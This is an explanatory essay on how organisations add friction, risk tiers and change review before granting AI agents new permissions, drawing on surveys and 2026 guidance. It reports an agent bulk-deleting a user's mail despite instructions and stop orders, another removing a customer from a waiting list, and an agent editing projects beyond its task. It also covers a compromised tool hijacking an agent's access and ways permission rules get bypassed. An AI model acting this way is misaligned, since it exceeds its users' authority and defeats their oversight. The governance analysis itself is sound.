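# Deliberate friction in granting AI agents new capabilities and permissions

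## What an agent is granted, and why granting it might be made slow

Deliberate friction is time, effort or another person's agreement that an organisation intentionally requires before something happens, such as a second signature on a large payment. Organisations that run AI agents, software that acts on a user's behalf, have to decide how much friction to require before an agent is allowed to do more, such as alter live records, spend money or work for hours unchecked. An agent can do damage that nobody can undo if there is too little friction, but too much may lead staff to sign without reading or find another way to give the agent what it needs. The subject draws on computer security, and also on law and public administration, where scholars argued about the uses of paperwork and delay before today's agents existed.

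An AI agent carries out tasks by using software tools, and it chooses its own steps. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes the usual design as a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to ordinary software that lets it run external tools. If a user asks for help tidying a mailbox, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent with a mail tool deletes the messages. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that agents can accomplish underspecified objectives. The user names a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, so whoever gives an agent access cannot list in advance everything it will do with that access.

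Suppose a company has a coding agent with an account on its test database, a copy filled with invented customers, where a mistake does little harm. The agent can read this database but not change it. When an invoice total is wrong, the agent reads the relevant tables, finds the fault and drafts a correction, which an engineer applies by hand. The engineers now want permission for the agent to apply such corrections itself on the production database, which holds real customers' records and serves the company's website.

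### Capability and permission

A capability is what an agent can do with its model and connected tools. A permission is what the systems it acts on allow it to do. The coding agent already has most of the capability that the engineers' plan requires. The same command deletes a column in both databases, so a model that can write it for one can write it for the other. But the agent lacks permission, because it has no account from which the production database will accept the command.

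A grant is a decision that gives an agent a capability or a permission it did not have. A company grants a capability when it connects a payment service to the agent. It grants a permission when it gives the agent's database account write access, which leaves the model unchanged.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure built on this distinction at the oil company ExxonMobil. It compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need approval first. Reviewers rate an agent on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for how much autonomy the company will allow it. The autonomy rating can be lower than the capability rating but not higher.

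One of their systems is close to the running example. It looks after a data platform that takes in readings from drilling sensors. When an employee tells it to find and fix a gap in the data, it reads the job logs to diagnose the cause and starts a backfill job, which reloads the missing data. Reviewers put its capability at the fourth level, high enough to pursue a goal without supervision. The company runs it at the third, where a person monitors the work and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised backfill job can corrupt the systems that depend on the data. Zheng and colleagues add that the company could drop it to the second level, where it would only recommend repairs, or bring it back up, without reassessing the model. They leave evaluating their framework to later work, so it remains open whether reviewers using it pick the right level.

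The two ratings can also differ in the other direction. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision and note that a fairly weak agent can work alone if its task is simple and well bounded. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor basis for a grant. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and metrics, finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A high score means the company's agent can probably write a correct database change, but it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong one would do or whether anyone could reverse it.

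Allowing an agent to act once is a smaller decision than granting it a lasting permission, but both choices can appear on the same screen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause before running a project's tests and show the user several options. "Yes" lets the command run once. The option below it also saves a rule that allows the same command in every later session on that project without asking again. Choosing the second option takes no more effort, but it creates standing access, a permission that lasts until someone removes it.

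### An instruction is not a permission

The company might try to avoid the question by giving the agent write access and telling it to check with an engineer before each change. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described what happened when she relied on such an instruction. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and, as Krebs on Security (2026) observed, is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life.

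Yue asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent it four messages, first asking what it was doing and then ordering it to stop, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the incident and described her screenshots.

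Yue said the arrangement had worked well on a small trial inbox. By her account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, for *Fortune*, that she called it a "rookie mistake". Whatever removed the instruction from the agent's working text, the mail account went on accepting deletions because nobody had withdrawn the agent's right to delete.

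*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with this case and concludes that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily set an enforced boundary, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late. Yan uses "overreach" to mean an agent's action beyond what the user asked for. Yue's orders to stop had the same weakness as her first instruction, because they were also text for the model to act on.

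Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes written instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the surrounding software enforces whatever the model tries. An administrator can write rules that allow an action, require a person's approval first, or deny it, and a deny rule overrides the other two.

Enforcement varies in strength. Among 21 proposed permission systems, Michael and Roesner distinguish designs that rely on the agent's best effort to comply, designs in which a second model judges each action and may judge the same action differently another time, and designs in which ordinary code applies a fixed rule. Even a fixed rule can miss actions if it is applied in the wrong place. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not match the same command with an extra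 option between "git" and "push". For the coding agent, it is more reliable to enforce the restriction in the production database. If the agent's account cannot write to that database, a command to delete a column fails however the agent phrases it.

### What friction consists of and what it is for

The joint guidance from the six agencies includes an invented but realistic case in which an organisation leaves friction out. The organisation uses an agent to handle procurement and, to save trouble, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of that access. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step. The case shows that easily granted permissions can cause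 harm long after the decision, and by a route that the person deciding never considered.

Friction is usually added at a gate, a point where a grant or an action stops until a stated condition is met. The simplest condition is a waiting period. For example, the company might wait at least three working days before deciding a request for production access. Requiring a written justification makes more work for the engineer, who has to say which tables the agent would change, why a person cannot go on making the changes, and how to restore the data if a change goes wrong. The company can also require approval from someone with less at stake in the project, either for the grant or for each action. The form Michael and Roesner found most often in commercial agents is the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or deny one action while the agent works. Permissions can also expire, which moves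 the effort to the time of renewal. If the agent's write access lapses after a week, somebody must request it again, and a permission nobody needs ends without anyone having to notice it.

*Friction-in-Design Regulation* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023), which discusses digital platforms in general, also mentions asking people a question to test whether they understand the consequences of what they are about to do. An approver at the company might have to state what would happen to open orders if the agent's change failed halfway.

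One of the four benefits that designers expect from such gates is that they make people think. An engineer who has to write down how to restore the data, for example, may discover that no one has tested the backup. Frischmann and Benesch argue that the drive to remove friction for efficiency does hidden harm to basic human capabilities, and they want delays and notices that prompt people to deliberate.

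Friction can also discourage requests of little value. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean the paperwork and waiting that stand between people and something they want, and he accepts that it can ration benefits by steering them towards those who need them most. Similarly, a permission form that takes two hours discourages engineers from requesting access they consider worth less than two hours of their time. But how much an engineer wants the access is not a reliable guide to how much harm the agent could do with it, so an engineer might give up on a harmless convenience yet still request dangerous access to meet a deadline.

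A third benefit of friction is that it creates a record. Sunstein notes that sludge can yield information that officials need. The six agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges, or to pass authority on without approval, unless the delegation carries an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. If a company finds in March that a customer's balance is wrong, it can then look up who gave the agent write access in January and why.

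The last reason for delay is to gather evidence. During a three-day wait, the agent could rehearse the proposed changes on the test database while an engineer counts its errors. If nobody uses the wait this way, the company delays the work without gaining any evidence.

Sunstein is sceptical of most such defences, which he finds are usually far more attractive in principle than in practice. He urges public and private institutions to audit their sludge routinely and weigh its burdens against what it achieves. He writes mainly about the sludge that governments impose on citizens, but his warning is more pressing for a company that wants to control its agents, because engineers can often go elsewhere when citizens often cannot.

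### Two expectations

On one view, friction makes people deliberate. Most careless grants come from habit and convenience, and a small obstacle is enough to counter both. An engineer who must justify a request to a colleague anticipates the colleague's questions and narrows the request before sending it, asking for a week's access to one table instead of permanent access to the whole database. The approver then has a specific proposal to consider and can refuse it. If this view is right, a company should put friction where a wrong decision would do the most harm and accept the lost hours in exchange for better decisions.

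The rival view starts from the same effort but predicts that people will try to reduce it, most easily by no longer reading the prompts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the difficulty for designers: users approve by reflex when there are too many prompts, but an agent can do irreversible damage when there are too few. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

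People can also save time by making one overly broad request. Suppose a request takes an engineer two hours, whatever its scope. Five requests over a month, each for a single table, take ten hours, while one request for every table takes two. When broad access takes no longer to request than narrow access, engineers have an incentive to seek more than the agent needs.

The remaining way to avoid the delay is to bypass the process. An engineer whose own account can already write to the production database may run the agent under that account. She then files no request, and the database log records the agent's actions under her name. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide about permissions, reports an argument that the industry's current mechanisms leave users caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy. If so, adding the usual friction may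 move users from one problem to the other.

The two views predict different things that a company could look for.

| What to look at | If cost makes people deliberate | If cost makes people evade |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Approvers refuse or amend dangerous requests far more often than harmless ones | Approvers pass both at about the same rate |
| Scope | Requests grow narrower and carry an end date | Requests grow fewer and broader, and agents never use much of the access |
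| Written reasons | Reasons differ from case to case and explain how to undo the change | The same few sentences recur |
| Production log | Nearly every change by an agent traces back to a grant | Agents' changes continue under staff accounts while requests fall |

Companies can easily collect several figures on friction, but they cannot tell from these figures alone whether it is working. Requests may drop because engineers have given up trivial ones or because they have found a way around the process. Approvers who refuse almost nothing may have stopped reading, or may be seeing only requests that the requesters have already improved. A four-day decision may involve four days of study, or five minutes of study after a long wait in a queue. The company needs independent knowledge of which requests were dangerous to work out the approval gate's catch rate, the share of dangerous requests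 it stops. It also needs to compare the production log with the register of grants.

Both views may be true in the same organization. A demanding form can make an engineer think hard about her request, even if the manager who receives forty such forms a week signs them without reading them.

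## Sorting requests by the harm they could do

When forty permission requests come in each week, a manager can study a few of them properly if most of the others never reach her. The company therefore needs a way to decide which requests to gate, and it must be quick enough to apply to all forty.

The simplest method sorts requests into two classes. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal-agent framework that lets tools run freely inside the agent's own environment and, by default, asks for the user's consent each time a tool reaches beyond it. This is easy to apply, but it requires the same click for opening a file as for calling a payment service. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions more finely, by whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage a wrong one would do. According to that paper, coarse classes delay safe actions, while very fine ones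 become a burden to maintain.

### Six questions about a request

The company should judge each request by the worst action it would permit, because the agent chooses its own steps. The engineers want the coding agent to correct invoice totals, but an account that can write to the invoice table can also blank every row.

They should start by asking whether the company could undo that action. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, distinguishes restoring the data from undoing the consequences. If the agent enters a wrong total and the billing system emails the invoice, an engineer can still restore the old figure, but the customer already has the wrong bill. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports a case in which an agent carried out its user's task partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not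 explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

How hard an action is to reverse can matter more than how autonomous the agent is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) orders twelve classes of action mainly by reversibility. When systems are judged by their actions alone, an unsupervised read-only agent ranks as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

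The harm a request could do also depends on how much the action can affect. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, assigns risk to the complete command rather than to the tool that runs it. A command meant to delete one duplicate invoice would delete every invoice if its filter were left out. A request to "use the delete command" is therefore too vague to sort. The engineer has to specify which rows the agent may delete, and the database has to enforce that limit.

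An action may also reach people outside the company, who don't have to help fix it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* rates an unsent draft email as a low-impact change and an email sent to an outsider as a more serious one.

The company should then ask whether the grant exposes private data or credentials, such as passwords and access keys. An agent that only reads data changes nothing, so it easily passes the earlier questions, but if it leaks someone's address, nobody can make that address private again. Exposing credentials is worse, because an agent that finds an administrator's password in a settings file can do whatever the administrator can.

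Duration matters because a request for one week covers work the engineer can describe today, while an open-ended grant also covers later tasks and later versions of the agent. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) advise organisations to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. Giving a permission an end date forces somebody to do this reassessment.

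The last question is whether the agent could use the grant to obtain more permissions. It could if the grant lets it create accounts, edit access rules or hand credentials to another agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* places this kind of delegation at the far end of its scale. The answers to the other five questions are of little use for such a grant, because the agent could change them afterwards.

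### Four tiers

The answers can sort requests into four tiers, which differ in what has to happen before the agent gets access.

- **Open:** the agent reads harmless information or changes a copy. The company logs the access and requires nothing else.
- **Recorded:** the agent makes small, recoverable changes to live data for a fixed period. The engineer writes down the reason and the end date, and the system then grants access automatically.
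- **Reviewed:** the company could not fully undo the worst action, or it would reach outsiders or expose private data or credentials. Open-ended permission to change live data also belongs here. Another person has to agree first.
- **Withheld:** the worst action would be irreversible and do more damage than the company is prepared to bear, or the agent could widen its own permissions. The agent may prepare the work, but a person carries it out.

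The withheld tier follows an argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Monitoring detects harm only once it has begun, and some harm cannot be rolled back. The paper concludes that when irreversible harm would exceed what an institution can accept, either the agent must not hold the permission or the action must go through a separate process with its own authorisation.

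Six requests for the coding agent would fall as follows.

| Request | What decides it | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Change the test database, no end date | Invented customers, easily replaced copy | Open |
| Correct totals on unsent invoices for a week, with old values kept | Live data, but few rows and a simple reversal | Recorded |
| Read customers' names and addresses for a week | Private data | Reviewed |
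| Email customers whose invoices changed, for a week | Reaches outsiders, who keep the message | Reviewed |
| Write to every production table, no end date | Could destroy all records, and nobody has tested the backup | Withheld |
| Create new database accounts | Could give itself further access | Withheld |

An engineer can move a request to a less strict category by making it safer. Write access to every table moves from withheld to reviewed if she successfully rehearses restoring the production database from its backup and the loss of any data written since the last backup would be tolerable. Dropping the end date from the invoice request makes it riskier, so it moves from recorded to reviewed.

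### How official guidance sorts actions

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has the most detailed official criteria among the 2026 guidance discussed here. It lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be: how much error the use can tolerate, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions and whether they can be reversed. It lists another five that affect how likely a failure is, including the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies tells organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It gives system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need human approval, and says that designers or operators,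 never the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

Both documents include likelihood, which the six questions leave out. Likelihood matters because an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful mistake at each step has a nearly five per cent chance of making at least one if it takes fifty steps between human checks. But a company seldom knows a new agent's error rate, whereas it can find out whether a table has a working backup. Likelihood is more useful for deciding how often to check an agent than for excusing a dangerous grant from review.

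Neither document sorts requests by the length of the grant. IMDA says separately that permissions should normally be limited to a period or session, and the six agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete. Beyond sorting, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August. Taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out the engineers' plan, although the joint guidance also sets out approval procedures for high-stakes actions.

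IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a business automation company, uses an agent for its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of support ticket on how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and on whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

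Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again but cannot undo what the impostor read in the meantime. A reviewer checks a sample of these tickets biweekly, which may be too late.

### How practitioners say they decide

Software practitioners already sort agents' permission requests informally. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and four colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether a wider group recognised the same habits. The permission questions went to 107 of the survey's respondents.

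| Attitude to the request | Share of the 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access 98%; controlled or isolated environment 82%; clearly bounded scope 81%; trusted tool or vendor 57%; safeguards on risky actions 55% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files 69%; action that does not fit the task 67% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data 62%; email or other personal information 59%; full administrator rights 56%; deletion 23% |

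These answers mostly match the six questions. They also show why "read-only" is a poor category by itself, since nearly everyone favours it but most would refuse an agent access to sensitive data. The reported answers don't mention duration. Respondents instead consider whether an action fits the task, which a tier assigned in advance cannot determine. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too without exceeding its permissions.

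Forty-eight per cent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. About a third skim them, a third check which file the request names, and a quarter look at the command or title. A fifth approve by default, while 22 per cent refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. Many read more closely when the stakes are higher. Seventy-seven per cent take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent over unexpected requests.

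People take less care as requests become familiar. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee who kept seeing similar requests "stopped caring". Others had grown more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with a particular agent. That may be reasonable if the agent has made few mistakes, but approving the hundredth request to delete a folder can destroy as much as approving the first. Deadlines also make people less careful. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing and shipping the result once it passed a test.

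All of this is self-reported. Salerno and colleagues did not watch participants or examine their logs, and they recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media. They suspect that more than a third have become careless. The answers are also hard to reconcile, since 70 per cent said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. The study is better evidence of which requests practitioners think are dangerous than of how they handle those requests when they are busy.

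### How sorting fails

A command that looks harmless can still run any code the agent chooses. For example, a project's tests are programs. If a Claude Code user permanently allows running them, an agent that may edit the project's files can write a test that deletes a database and then run it without asking. Similarly, the Unix command "find", which lists files, has an option that runs another program on each file it lists.

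IMDA describes a partial defence in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. If a user has approved a command that downloads documentation and the agent later adds a second instruction that writes a file, the software can ask for approval again. This works only when the software notices the change. Sorting requests by what the command could reach is safer. If the machine that runs the tests holds no production password and has no connection to the production database, even a malicious test can damage only the copy of the database.

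Small grants can also add up to a large one. In the table of six requests, a reviewer might approve access to customers' addresses on Monday and the email tool on Thursday, each for good reasons. An agent with both could send the whole customer list to a stranger, if the tool accepts any recipient. Several agents can create the same problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that a group can carry out a combined action that no member could perform alone. Liu and colleagues give a system of agents the highest tier that any of its members holds, but this can miss two moderate agents that are dangerous together. The reviewer should therefore sort each request by the harm the agent could do with everything it would hold after the grant, including what other agents could do for it.

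The third failure is that requests drift into higher tiers than they warrant. Reviewers have a reason to rate too high, because they may be blamed for an accident if they rate a request too low, while the delay caused by a high rating falls on someone else. The scoring rules can make this worse. ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, rates an agent as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, and a single high rating puts it in the top tier. They chose this rule so that an average could not hide a serious danger. But long-term memory counts as high, so an assistant that only remembers its user's preferences is in the same tier as one that can move money.

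If each dimension independently had a one-in-ten chance of a high rating, about 72 per cent of agents would reach the top tier with twelve dimensions, and about 47 per cent with six. Real ratings overlap, which lowers these figures, but adding a dimension can only move agents up. The four tiers above have the same weakness, because one bad answer is enough to require a review. The manager with forty requests a week would have four careful reviews to do if a tenth of requests reached her, and 29 if 72 per cent did.

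Urgency needs a separate label from harm because a deadline has no bearing on what the agent could destroy. If urgent requests go to the front of the queue, engineers also have a reason to call every request urgent. The company can also track the share of requests in each tier. Dayos's 10 per cent is one company's figure for support tickets, not a target for others, but if the top tier grows from a tenth of requests to half, someone should reread a sample of them. If most are routine, the criteria are too broad. If they really are dangerous, the company needs narrower requests or more reviewers, since relabelling them would only hide the problem.

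## Reviewing a change before it is made

Requests in the reviewed tier need another person's agreement, and most companies already have a procedure for obtaining it. In this procedure, called change control, people describe, review, approve and record a proposed change to a running system. Engineers used it for databases and networks long before they had agents. Its most formal version, approval by a committee, has a poor reputation among software teams, based largely on surveys. Those surveys provide stronger evidence about its effect on delay than about its effect on safety.

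### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the coding agent has spent a week correcting totals on unsent invoices in the production database, and the engineers now want it to keep that permission indefinitely. An engineer first submits a request explaining what will change and why. She then assesses the risk by working out the worst action the permission would allow. She attaches test evidence and a plan for who would undo the change, how, and how quickly. Someone with the authority to refuse then decides. If that person approves, the engineers roll out the change, ideally to a small part of the system first, and watch for problems. Some weeks later, they check whether the change had the effect described in the request.

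Meta follows much the same order for code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers describe each change and its test plan, respond to colleagues' comments, release the accepted version in stages and then monitor the logs, ready to roll the change back.

A company has to have a plan for reversing a change before approving it, because if it writes the plan during an outage, it may find that its backup doesn't work. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey of software professionals, only 40 per cent of respondents said they tested disaster recovery on production systems at least once a year.

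The engineer's request might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The agent's account may update the "total" column of unsent invoices in the production database, with no end date |
| Reason | Engineers applied 31 such corrections by hand last month, and each waited about a day |
| Worst action | Wrong totals on up to 20 invoices an hour until someone notices |
| Limits | The database rejects writes to other columns, writes to sent invoices, and more than 20 changes an hour |
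| Test evidence | 200 rehearsals on the test database, 198 correct. Both errors involved foreign currency, so the database now blocks those invoices. One week in production: nine corrections, all correct |
| Reversal | The database keeps old totals for 90 days. The engineer on call restores them with a script, which took ten minutes in a rehearsal |
| Approver | The billing manager, who does not work on the agent |
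| Rollout | One region for two weeks, then all regions |
| Later review | After 30 days, and whenever the agent's model, tools or working hours change |

A reviewer should give the clean week in production little weight. An agent that gets one correction in ten wrong has a 39 per cent chance of getting nine in a row right. The 200 rehearsals are stronger evidence, and they exposed a specific weakness that the engineers could block.

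### What counts as a change to an agent

A company's change process may start only when somebody edits code or an account. An agent can become more dangerous without either.

Expanding an agent's credentials is the easiest change to notice, because an administrator has to alter the account. A new tool also needs a request, even if it looks harmless, because the agent can combine it with the tools and permissions it already has.

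If a company replaces an agent's model but keeps its permissions, the database account stays the same, but the 200 rehearsals tested the old model. Companies can easily lose track of such switches. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers gained access to three major new models between September 2025 and February 2026. The company's usage logs didn't record which model a developer was using, so the researchers could not tell when anyone switched. A company with logs like these could not connect a rise in an agent's errors to a new model.

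Letting an agent run longer unattended increases the risk of a harmful mistake, even if the model and its access stay the same. If one step in a thousand goes harmfully wrong, moving from 50 unchecked steps to 200 raises the chance of at least one such mistake from nearly 5 per cent to about 18 per cent.

The company could rerun the 200 rehearsals automatically after each model update, suspend the permission if the agent makes more errors than before, and send only those cases to a person. If every update needed a full review, reviewers would soon approve them as a formality.

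### Separation of duties and the advisory board

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person should control a change from beginning to end. In practice, someone other than the author has to approve it. DORA cites the payment card industry's security standard and the risk framework for US federal agencies as examples of rules that require this.

When the coding agent could only draft corrections, an engineer read each one before applying it. The new permission would let the agent apply them itself. The review of the grant and the limits in the database would then have to prevent the mistakes that the engineer used to catch.

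Companies have traditionally separated duties with a change advisory board, a group drawn from several departments that meets on a fixed schedule to approve or refuse proposed changes. The main alternative is peer review, in which a colleague on the author's team reads and approves the change.

### What the surveys found about outside approval

DORA is a research programme that surveys software professionals about how they release software and how well it runs. Its evidence on external approval, meaning sign-off by a board or a senior manager outside the team, goes back to Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed the surveys from 2014 to 2017 in their 2018 book, *Accelerate*. Yates quotes the book's conclusion that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all" in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, an article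 published by a company that sells deployment software.

Three outcomes from the surveys matter here. Lead time is the time from when an engineer commits code to when it works in production. Restore time is how long the team takes to recover from a failure. The change failure rate is the share of changes that degrade the service and need a repair.

| With external approval | Puppet Labs, 2014 | The 2018 book | DORA, 2019 |
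|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 9,200 people, surveyed in December 2013 | Surveys from 2014 to 2017 | Almost 1,000 people |
| Lead time | Throughput, which includes lead time, was much worse | Worse | Part of a combined score, which was worse |
| Restore time | No effect | Worse | Part of the combined score |
| Change failure rate | Negligible improvement | No correlation | No evidence of improvement |

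The 2019 combined score sorted respondents into four groups by lead time, restore time, change failure rate and release frequency. Respondents whose organisations required external approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved and were confident of a timely answer were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest group.

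The evidence on delay is convincing because the cause is plain. Yates points out that if a board meets once a week, a change that took an hour to write can wait 168 hours for approval. This delay also makes the figure of 2.6 less informative than it looks, because lead time is part of the score. A board would push an organisation towards the lowest group by lengthening lead time, even if it had no effect on failures.

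### Why the safety result is weaker

Respondents estimated their failure rates by choosing one of six bands, the lowest of which was 0 to 15 per cent. In 2019 the typical respondent in three of the four performance groups chose that lowest band. If a board had cut an organisation's failure rate from 12 per cent to 3, the organisation's staff would have chosen the same band before and after.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because each respondent answered at a single point in time and the survey could not show whether the board or the failures came first. Yates says that companies sometimes set up boards after a series of failed deployments, much as Amazon introduced temporary review rules after outages. DORA also observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals.

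This problem could hide a benefit of boards. If failure-prone companies are more likely to adopt boards, and boards do nothing, then companies with boards should report more failures than companies without them. The 2018 book found no correlation between boards and failures. The survey data fit the explanation that boards are useless and companies adopt them for unrelated reasons, such as regulation, but they also fit the explanation that boards bring failure-prone companies back to average.

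DORA also reports evidence that more approvals slow the process, which leads teams to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches carry more risk. If that is right, boards might stop some bad changes while the larger batches introduce others. A company could then keep the benefit of outside review by reviewing small changes promptly.

The findings are also limited by sampling, since DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that this probably favoured organisations already familiar with the methods it recommends. The link between change approval and performance also met a looser test of statistical significance than most links in its model. The 2019 report describes the 2014 result inconsistently. One sentence says heavyweight approval was negatively correlated with failure rates, which would mean fewer failures, but the next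 paragraph cites the 2014 report as finding no such benefit. The 2014 report calls the effect negligible.

A bigger problem for a company deciding about agents is that the failure rate counts only changes that disrupt a service. If an agent used its new access to send customers' addresses to a stranger, the leak would not be counted, because the website would keep running and nobody would have to roll anything back. DORA studied software releases, most of which a team can reverse, so its results provide little evidence about whether outside approval prevents rare and irreversible harm.

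### Forrester's different question

The research company Forrester viewed change control more favourably because it asked about its quality. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, the share of time a service is working. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or the change failure rate.

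Forrester argues that DORA compared centralised with decentralised approval but did not test whether a company should have a change process at all. That is a fair reading of the surveys, since DORA recommends peer review and automated tests, both forms of change control. Forrester found that organisations moving to faster, more flexible development were more likely than others to think their change process identified risk well. These organisations also saw it as essential for coordination.

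Forrester's article doesn't define "effective" or give a sample size, and staff whose systems rarely fail are likely to call their change process effective for that reason. Still, neither Forrester nor DORA found a safety benefit in sending every change to a board, and DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake because people then can't concentrate on the risky ones.

### Who knows enough to judge

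A change advisory board brings together people with different knowledge, but few of them know much about any one change. Yates describes meetings in which each change concerns only one or two members, and the board asks of every change whether it will cause downtime and whether there is a plan to roll it back. The engineer's request would pass easily, because correcting a total causes no downtime and the script restores old values in ten minutes.

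Suppose, however, that the billing system emails all pending invoices at six every evening. If the agent enters a wrong total at 5:55, the company has five minutes to reverse it before the bill goes out. A colleague on the engineer's team might check the script line by line and never learn about the six o'clock emails. The billing manager would see the problem at once, even if she couldn't read the script.

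The company should therefore choose an approver who understands what the worst action would affect, and who may be outside the team. Yates similarly suggests that a web developer who alters a database procedure might prefer a review from a database administrator. For the invoice request, a colleague could check the script while the billing manager considers the consequences, without waiting for a meeting.

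Peer review also depends on an author who can explain the change. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described asking colleagues why they had written something a certain way and being told that the AI had done it and they had left it as it was. If an agent drafts the request for its own permissions, the engineer who submits it may know no more about the risks than the reviewer.

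Automated checks are better at confirming facts than at judging whether a plan makes sense. A test can attempt a forbidden write before every release and confirm that the database rejects it, which a person would soon tire of doing. It won't catch the problem with the six o'clock email unless someone writes a rule for it. But once the billing manager has pointed out the problem, the engineers can program the system to hold every corrected invoice until the next day, so later reviewers don't have to remember it.

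This leaves boards with questions that no single team should settle. DORA recommends that they coordinate between teams and decide major trade-offs, such as how much business risk to accept for a faster launch. A board could decide whether agents should write to financial records at all and leave the terms of each request to people who know the system.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Agents increase the number of changes that need review, and recent DORA research suggests that many organisations are struggling to cope. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) summarises the effect on delivery as higher throughput, often with less stability.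 According to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), a podcast episode about DORA's May 2026 report, organisations without strong reviews become more chaotic when they adopt AI.

A study by He and colleagues examined code review at one company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The monthly number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

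| Share of changes receiving | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because volume also tripled, these percentages understate the shift. For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now makes 310, and the number with no human review has risen from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers probably spent less time on each change, though some may have read carefully and had nothing to add.

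The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though He and colleagues caution that many defects and incidents do not lead to reversals. They also regard this company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, as an unusually favourable case.

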